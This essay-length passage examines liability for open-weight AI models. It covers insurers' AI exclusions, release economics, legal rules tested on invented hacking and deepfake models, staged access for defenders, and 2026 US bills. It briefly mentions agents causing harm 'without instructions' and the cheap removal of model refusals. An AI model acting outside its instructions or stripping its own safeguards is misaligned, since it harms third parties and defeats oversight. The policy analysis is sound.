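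In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed product. OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the most advanced models. Fear of lawsuits could explain why the company opened only the weaker model, but so could concern about safety or reluctance to give away what it was about to sell.

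No major developer appears to have withdrawn an open model in 2026 and blamed lawsuits. Chinese developers kept publishing strong ones. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the developer of Kimi K3 said it would publish the model's weights at the end of July. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, but their immediate fear was government restriction rather than lawsuits. The letter followed reports that American officials were considering measures that could stop companies from using Chinese models.

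On this evidence, the case that liability has driven open models off the market is weaker than for any of the historical products, including LYMErix. Searle and Merrell Dow named litigation as a reason for withdrawing their products and disclosed some of its cost, but no AI developer has published comparable figures. As with the earlier products, though, a decision never to launch a model would seldom become public.

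### Insurers prepare to exclude AI

Insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine before it had injured anyone, and some are now preparing to exclude generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Since January 2026 they have been able to use three standard exclusions written by ISO, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

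- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy.
- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury, the part of a policy that usually covers defamation.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work, which makes it the most relevant to a developer that has released a model.

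The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI.

It is not clear how many insurers use these clauses. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, said in July 2026 that he did not know. A lawyer who works on insurance disputes expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but said some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it by default.

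Lawsuits involving AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. Most concern matters such as copyright, privacy and statements to shareholders, not injuries caused with downloaded models, so the exclusions are an early warning. Nobody has reported an AI developer losing its insurance and then giving up a product, as Searle did. The largest developers could pay most claims themselves, so losing insurance would matter more to a small company.

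### A product with no price

Developers have kept releasing open models despite expected liability because they benefit in ways other than direct profit. An open model can attract engineers and customers, weaken a rival that charges for a similar product, or persuade other companies to build on the developer's technology. Read literally, the exit condition leaves out these benefits and compares expected liability only with margin. A free download earns no margin, so under that reading any liability at all should end open release.

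The developer can usually also keep the model closed and charge for it, so it compares two options. It will publish the weights if

B − L(open) > R − L(closed)

where B is what an open release is worth to it, R is what it would earn from a closed one, and the two L terms are total expected liability under each option. What matters is the difference in liability between them, which could go either way. An open model may bring fewer successful claims, because victims cannot trace it. But the developer cannot step in when something goes wrong, so its worst case may be much worse.

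| All figures invented | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | $90 million | $100 million |
| Expected liability from ordinary claims | $10 million | $30 million |
| Net value | $80 million | $70 million |
| Net value if open release adds a 2% chance of a $1 billion judgment | $60 million | $70 million |

In this example, the developer would publish the model if it considered only ordinary claims. A small chance of a $1 billion judgment adds $20 million to the expected cost and reverses the decision. Insurers faced a similar problem with copper IUDs because they could not rule out losses as large as those from the Dalkon Shield. A developer that could not pay $1 billion would care less about this risk, so liability discourages wealthy developers most. They are also the developers best able to test a model before release.

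Unlike Lederle, a developer cannot raise the price of a free download to cover lawsuits. Merrell Dow could prevent most new claims by withdrawing its product, but a model's developer cannot, because existing copies stay in use. Fear of lawsuits should therefore mainly affect the decision whether to release a model at all.

Open models also meet several of the conditions that made earlier withdrawals wasteful. Most of their value goes to people other than the developer. By August 2025 developers had shared about 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hacking, fraud and false rumours were common before these models existed, so a victim may easily blame a model wrongly. However, a developer can do more to reduce the danger than Merrell Dow could. It can filter the training data, test a modified version of the model before release,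 or give trusted users early access. If courts give credit for such steps, liability could make open models safer without stopping their release.

### Developers beyond the reach of American courts

An American court judgment is a serious threat to Google or Meta, which have most of their staff and property in the United States. It is much less of a threat to a developer in China with no American assets to seize. Both open models in AISI's July comparison came from Chinese companies. If liability led every American company to stop publishing weights, anyone in the United States, including criminals, could still download those models.

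Liability could still affect when a dangerous ability becomes freely available. The most capable models are American and closed. If the weights of one were published today, everyone would gain abilities that open models might otherwise take 4 to 7 months to reach. Discouraging that release would give companies and governments those months to repair their systems. Discouraging the release of an American model no better than the Chinese ones already online would achieve very little, and the public would lose any extra competition and research the model might have brought.

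Injured people may also sue other defendants. They can sue an American business that builds a product on a Chinese model, or an American website that distributes the weights, and they have more reason to do so if the original developer is out of reach. Patients sued DuPont for a similar reason when Vitek could not pay. A small software company might then find an American model safer, because its developer could share the cost of a judgment. But that option may not exist if liability has discouraged American developers from publishing their models.

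## Legal rules that could separate dangerous models from harmless ones

A well-designed liability rule would let developers publish harmless AI models without fear of a long lawsuit, but still make them pay for carelessly releasing dangerous ones. Lawmakers have tried to sort models by size, who supplies them, what the developer knew and how they perform in tests. Other proposals would spread or limit the losses without sorting the models. Congress is considering several AI liability bills but has passed none.

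Three invented models, all free to download, make the rules easier to compare:

- The assistant is a small general model that a university trained for $2 million. It drafts letters and summarises documents, and has no dangerous skill.
- The hacking model is a strong general model that cost a company $300 million. It is an excellent programmer, but it also lets people with little training break into networks that they could not enter with existing tools.
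- The deepfake model is a small image model that one person adapted for $500 to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images.

Ideally, a court would quickly dismiss any claim over the assistant. The company behind the hacking model would pay damages if it released the model carelessly, and the maker of the deepfake model would pay damages to the people in the images.

### Size and training cost

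In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have stayed responsible for copies that other people modified, unless the modification cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the developer of a large open model would have been responsible for almost every altered copy.

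Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The deepfake model illustrates his point, although the bill was not meant to address that kind of harm. The rule handles the other two models well, exempting the assistant and covering the hacking model. It is also easy to apply, because a developer knows what it spent.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold from the measure it replaced and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law gives victims no new right to compensation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a safety bill for the most advanced models that passed in Illinois and a bipartisan federal draft on the same subject, called the Great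 American AI Act of 2026.

Any threshold can impose different duties on nearly identical models. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $99 million on training would have had none of the bill's duties, and one that spent $101 million would have had all of them. Companies close to the threshold therefore have a reason to stay just under it. Training also gets cheaper over time. If the cost of reaching a given level of skill halved every year, a model as good as the hacking model would cost $75 million in two years and fall outside the rule. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more harmless models.

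The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposed any liability for developers of general-purpose models. He wrote that a model's creator cannot rule out harmful uses, just as the maker of a web browser or calculator cannot (quoted in Willison, 2024). He expected that under liability only big companies with large legal teams would make such tools, and he preferred to regulate risky uses, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. A cost threshold addresses much of his concern about small developers. Regulating uses works for hospitals because they follow rules, but it does little to stop criminals.

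### Commercial and non-commercial suppliers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

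The exclusion depends on the supplier's motive, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. The university's assistant would probably be exempt. The company that released the hacking model to attract customers to its other services probably would not be, but a charity could publish the same weights and escape liability. The maker of the deepfake model would also escape liability if he asked for nothing in return.

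The directive also excludes many likely victims. Only individuals can claim, so a business could not use it after a break-in. Psychological injury counts if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, but humiliation alone does not.

The exclusion is more useful when a company builds a free model into a paid product. The company is then liable for defects in the whole product, including the model, but the model's non-commercial developer is not. An injured person can sue the company, which chose the model and could have tested it. The rule is easy to apply unless the parties dispute whether a free release was commercial.

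Sorting models by openness is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as open-source AI. Tech Policy Press's *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* describes openness as a spectrum and opposes exemptions. It also argues that licence terms are meaningless against scammers and hostile governments, which already operate outside the law.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over a developer's fault. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and let courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Part of the debate concerns harm during testing, where the Product Liability Directive is little help because it covers only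 products that have reached the market.

### What the developer knew and controlled

A 2025 California law, AB 621, lets people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly help to make or spread them. If a company provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, and doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence of what the site does, the law presumes that the company is knowingly helping.

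A rule of this kind works well for the deepfake model, whose maker knew its purpose. It could also apply to a website that kept distributing the weights after a complaint. Notifying the website is useful because it can remove the download, although nobody can recall the copies already in use. The developer of the original image model, which has many innocent uses, would not be liable merely because someone adapted it.

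A second California law of 2025, AB 316, stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

For general-purpose models, lawmakers could adapt the 1998 implant law, which lets a court dismiss a supplier of raw materials at the start of a case. An AI version might dismiss the developer of an open-weight model unless it:

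- ran the service that caused the harm;
- described the model inaccurately;
- promoted the harmful use;
- knew at the time of release that the model had a dangerous skill.

The implant law has no exception like the last one, which depends on what a supplier knew. Without such an exception, the company behind the hacking model could get out of the case in the same way as the university behind the assistant. Adding one would force the company to hand over its test results, while still letting the university leave the case after filing a short statement.

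An exception for knowledge also gives developers a reason not to test. Chrysler's calculation about its door latch became evidence against it, and a developer that never tests whether its model can hack has no such document to disclose. The law could treat developers as knowing whatever a standard test would have revealed, but someone would have to create that test and keep it up to date.

### What the model adds to existing risks

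A court could hold developers liable only for a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Researchers could estimate this by asking one group of beginners to break into a simulated network with the new model and a similar group to try with the best tools already online, then comparing the results.

Suppose 10 in 100 attackers succeed with the old tools and 30 in 100 with the new model. The model then accounts for two thirds of the successful attacks by people using it, and a victim can show that the attack would more likely than not have failed without it. If only 15 in 100 succeed with the new model, it accounts for one third, and no victim can meet that standard on those figures alone. A drug maker escapes liability in the same way when its drug raises the risk of a disease by half.

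A series of small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one for which nobody is liable. If five successive releases each raised attackers' success rate by half, the rate would climb from 10% to about 76%, although no single release had doubled it. Courts could avoid this by making each developer pay for its share of the added risk, but they would need to know which model each attacker had used.

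The marginal-risk rule exempts the assistant and covers the hacking model if it is the first open model with that skill. It may also exempt the deepfake model, because many similar models are already available. Exempting a general tool that adds nothing new is reasonable, but exempting a tool whose maker designed it to violate people is a bad result.

### Protection in return for testing

A safe harbour gives legal protection to those who meet stated conditions, such as passing an outside test. The American precedent is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which Congress passed because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed to stop a terrorist attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each company's application and considers, among other things, whether the product works, how large the possible liability is, and whether the company would withhold the product without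 protection. The last two criteria are close to the conditions for a wasteful withdrawal.

The Act offers two levels of protection. "Designation" caps the company's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. "Certification" adds a presumption that the company has a complete defence, which a claimant can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application. Both apply only to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

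Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. After a gunman attacked a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM agreed to pay victims up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

Recent AI bills use the same idea but set different conditions for protection. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified the model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act (2025) would protect developers of AI tools for professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published technical documents about the model. Publishing these documents helps a doctor judge a tool but does not establish that the tool is safe.

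The main objection to safe harbours is that a developer could gain immunity by passing a weak test. The FDA cleared Vitek's jaw implant on the basis of a paper comparison with an older product. If that clearance had carried legal protection, thousands of injured patients would have lost their claims. AI tests can also be weak. The developer may choose and pay a lenient tester, or the tester may examine a model with its refusals intact when anyone who downloads it can remove them.

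Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving a tested model a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant can rebut. They can also withdraw protection from a developer that hid information, and require testers to try modified copies. An expiry date is less useful for open models, because ending the protection after two years does not remove the copies already in circulation.

Testing also costs money, which matters most to developers of harmless models. A $200,000 evaluation would be trivial for the company with the hacking model but would add 10% to the cost of the university's assistant. A cheap automated screening test could save the university most of that money.

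| Rule | Assistant | Hacking model | Deepfake model | Cost to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost above $100 million | Exempt | Covered until training gets cheaper | Missed | Very low |
| Commercial supply only | Exempt | Covered if the release is commercial | Missed if free | Low, unless the motive is disputed |
| Knowledge or control | Dismissed early | Covered if the developer knew or should have tested | Covered | Moderate |
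| Marginal risk only | Exempt | Covered if it is the first with the skill | Missed if similar models exist | High |
| Safe harbour for tested models | Protected after paying for a test | Covered unless the test is weak | Covered | Moderate, and partly paid by harmless models |

Rules based on knowledge and control come closest to sorting all three models correctly, but only if good tests exist to establish what a developer should have known. A cost threshold could limit the expensive tests to the largest models. A separate rule for tools designed to do harm would cover the deepfake model, whatever its size.

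### Funds, insurance, caps and time limits

A compensation fund like the childhood vaccine program would pay victims without proof of fault. That program depends on decisions regulators make in advance. The FDA's approval and the CDC's recommendation determine which vaccines the fund covers, and because of the table of recognised injuries, the special master often doesn't have to hold a trial on whether the vaccine caused the injury.

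No regulator approves open-weight models, and download counts do not measure use, because one person can copy a model many times. Hacking and fraud also happen without AI, and when a model did help, there is rarely evidence of which one. Without a list of recognised injuries, a compensation fund for open-weight models would have to investigate causation in every case or pay for a large part of all cybercrime. A levy of $1 per download on a model downloaded 3 million times a month would raise $36 million a year, and compensation for a single serious attack on a large company could use up that amount.

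Under a flat levy, developers would pay the same amount per download for the assistant as for the hacking model. A levy based on risk would require the same tests as a safe harbour. Sexual deepfakes are easier to recognise as a distinct injury, but a fund would move the cost from the person who built the tool to developers who had nothing to do with it.

Compulsory insurance would let insurers separate dangerous models from harmless ones by price, charging little for the assistant and a great deal for the hacking model. It would also ensure that victims could collect compensation when a developer had too little money to pay. But insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and if nobody will sell the cover, requiring it amounts to banning the models. Swine flu vaccine makers stopped bottling in 1976 because they lacked insurance, even though no law required them to have it.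 The university might find no insurer for a model it gives away, while the anonymous maker of the deepfake model would ignore the rule.

A liability cap can work alongside insurance, as it does for American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's operator carries private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to an industry total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond that. The system gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, and it works because there are few of them and each needs a federal licence.

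The largest AI companies could form a similar pool, but it would be hard to make a Chinese developer with no American assets join. A liability cap also does little to protect the assistant, because a university fears the cost of defending a weak claim more than a judgment of billions. For the hacking model, a cap removes the company's reason to worry about losses above the cap. That can be acceptable in the nuclear industry, where a regulator inspects every plant, but it is harder to justify without such a regulator.

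A time limit like the 18-year rule for aircraft would suit software better than it suits aircraft, since most of a model's marginal risk comes early. If other open models catch up within a year, claims over a five-year-old model will rarely concern harm that its release made possible. A five-year limit would barely weaken the company's incentives and would spare the university from indefinite liability. But it would apply equally to dangerous and harmless models, and someone might discover a deepfake of herself only after the limit had passed.

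### Early access for defenders

A developer can also let defenders use a model before everyone else. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how long this head start should last and how it should combine with liability. In the paper's economic model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw to break in. Liability here gives the bank, not the AI's developer, a reason to defend itself.

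1. Greater liability makes the bank search harder. But the attacker expects the flaws to disappear, so he hurries. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, which means that making the bank bear only part of the loss may be better than making it bear the whole.
2. A head start lets the bank make repairs while the attacker is still locked out. The longer it lasts, the more good strong incentives can do, so the best level of liability rises or at least does not fall.
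3. If the software has few flaws to begin with, a long enough head start makes full liability best.
4. Everyone else has to wait during the head start. If the model is very useful to them, a shorter wait with weaker liability can be the better combination.

The best policy may be to withhold the model, give access in stages or release it immediately, depending on these costs. A simpler calculation, with invented numbers and liability held fixed, illustrates this. Suppose the model will be useful for 24 months. Expected hacking losses are $600 million if it is released immediately, $200 million if it is released after three months, and $150 million if it is released after six. The table gives the model's value to the public minus those losses.

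| Value to the public per month | Release now | After 3 months | After 6 months | Never | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $4,200 million | $4,000 million | $3,450 million | $0 | Release now |
| $50 million | $600 million | $850 million | $750 million | $0 | Wait 3 months |
| $5 million | −$480 million | −$95 million | −$60 million | $0 | Withhold |

Gans also finds that when AI helps both sides find flaws faster, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the head start need not become longer because a faster bank can make more repairs in the same time.

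Courts could encourage staged access by treating it as evidence of reasonable care. The developer of an open-weight model would first host it, giving defenders a head start, and publish the weights later. The delay helps only while attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. It suits a model that can be used for hacking, because companies can repair their software in the meantime, but people have no comparable way to protect their photographs from a model that makes deepfakes.

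### Stronger liability or prior approval

The law makes people who use dynamite or keep tigers pay for resulting injuries even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous however much care people take. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* presents the idea as an alternative to having officials predict problems and set safety standards from a distance. The developer usually knows its model best, and liability would give it a reason to use that knowledge.

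Ordinary strict liability does not solve the problem of firms too poor to pay. Suppose a careless release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and the company has $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster. If the same carelessness has a 30% chance of causing a small accident first, punitive damages of $3 billion for that accident would add the missing $900 million to the company's expected loss.

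The proposal is ingenious, but it would require a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Juries struggled to judge whether Bendectin caused birth defects even with more than two dozen studies available. A small change in the estimate would change the award by billions of dollars, and insurers would find such awards very hard to price.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for misuse because developers receive only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is worth $1 billion to society, of which its developer gets $90 million, and that criminals will do $150 million of damage with it whatever precautions the developer takes. A strictly liable developer would keep the model private, and society would lose a net benefit of $850 million. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable. The problem is greatest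 for free downloads, where the developer's share of the benefit is smallest. Weil's rule would not affect the assistant, which is neither unusual nor especially dangerous, but it could discourage the release of a large model that does far more good than harm.

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, which matters when the harm could exceed what a developer owns and nobody can recall the model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a tax equal to expected harm may fail because developers disagree about how risky their models are and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. Liability has a similar weakness, since an overconfident developer will not expect to be sued. The paper proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the model or withdraw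 it. For open-weight models, the trial would have to end before the weights are published.

Regulators make mistakes too. The FDA let Vitek's implant onto the market too easily. It also took until 1999 to formally determine that Bendectin had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, 16 years after the withdrawal and seven years after a company asked. Requiring approval for every open model would impose that kind of delay on a low-risk assistant, so prior approval makes most sense for the few models with the most advanced dangerous skills.

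### The American proposals of 2026

By autumn 2026 the White House preferred to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts told reporters that existing law might not cover agents that cause harm without instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wanted more than lawsuits, and in a September letter to Senate leaders they called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

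Two earlier proposals are based on product liability. The AI LEAD Act would allow claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senator Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and companies that deploy AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Misuse of open models is now widely foreseeable, so a court that read this duty broadly could apply it to almost any capable model.

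The later proposals focus on agents and the most advanced models. Their effect on open-weight models will depend heavily on how they define a developer and its responsibilities.

| Proposal | Stage | What it would do | What matters for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Require design aimed at preventing catastrophe, and let the government block releases | Whether open models count as having "the most advanced capabilities" |
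| Hawley and Murphy bill | Introduced by early October | Make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law | Whether publishing weights makes a company the developer of a stranger's agent |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, 7 October | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents | Whether a downloaded copy is still the developer's agent |
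| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Set safety standards, and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Whether a criminal's deliberate use counts as "unintended" |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by early December | Require approval before the release of advanced models | Whether the model is advanced enough to need approval |

Rozen (2026) first reported the Senate talks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking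 reasonable steps. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it covers only models as capable as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it would exempt the assistant and the deepfake model, but it might also miss an open model that became equally dangerous a few months later.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further and add criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse. Holding users liable makes sense for open weights, because the person running a private copy is often the only one who can control it. Criminal liability for the developer is a much stronger deterrent. Insurance generally cannot cover a prison sentence, so even a small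 chance of prosecution could lead a cautious company to keep a useful model private.

CLAIM stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, wants to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A focus on agents is easier to apply to companies that run their own systems than to cases where a stranger downloads a model, connects it to other software and gives it a goal.

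The companies have also tried to shape the law. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and safety campaigners complained that it would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills and has sponsors from both parties. It would introduce civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors published a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act with the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce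 Department that could block dangerous models. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

An emergency order can shut down a hosted model, but it can only stop further official downloads of an open-weight model. The power to block a release therefore matters more for open weights. Hashim and colleagues report that most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by only a few months, they will match today's best closed systems long before those measures take effect.

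None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. States could therefore protect their residents better, but developers and insurers would face many sets of rules, a problem that also made vaccine liability hard to price in the 1980s.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan AI legislation after they take control in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The plans include independent testing and may clarify when companies are liable for harm. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
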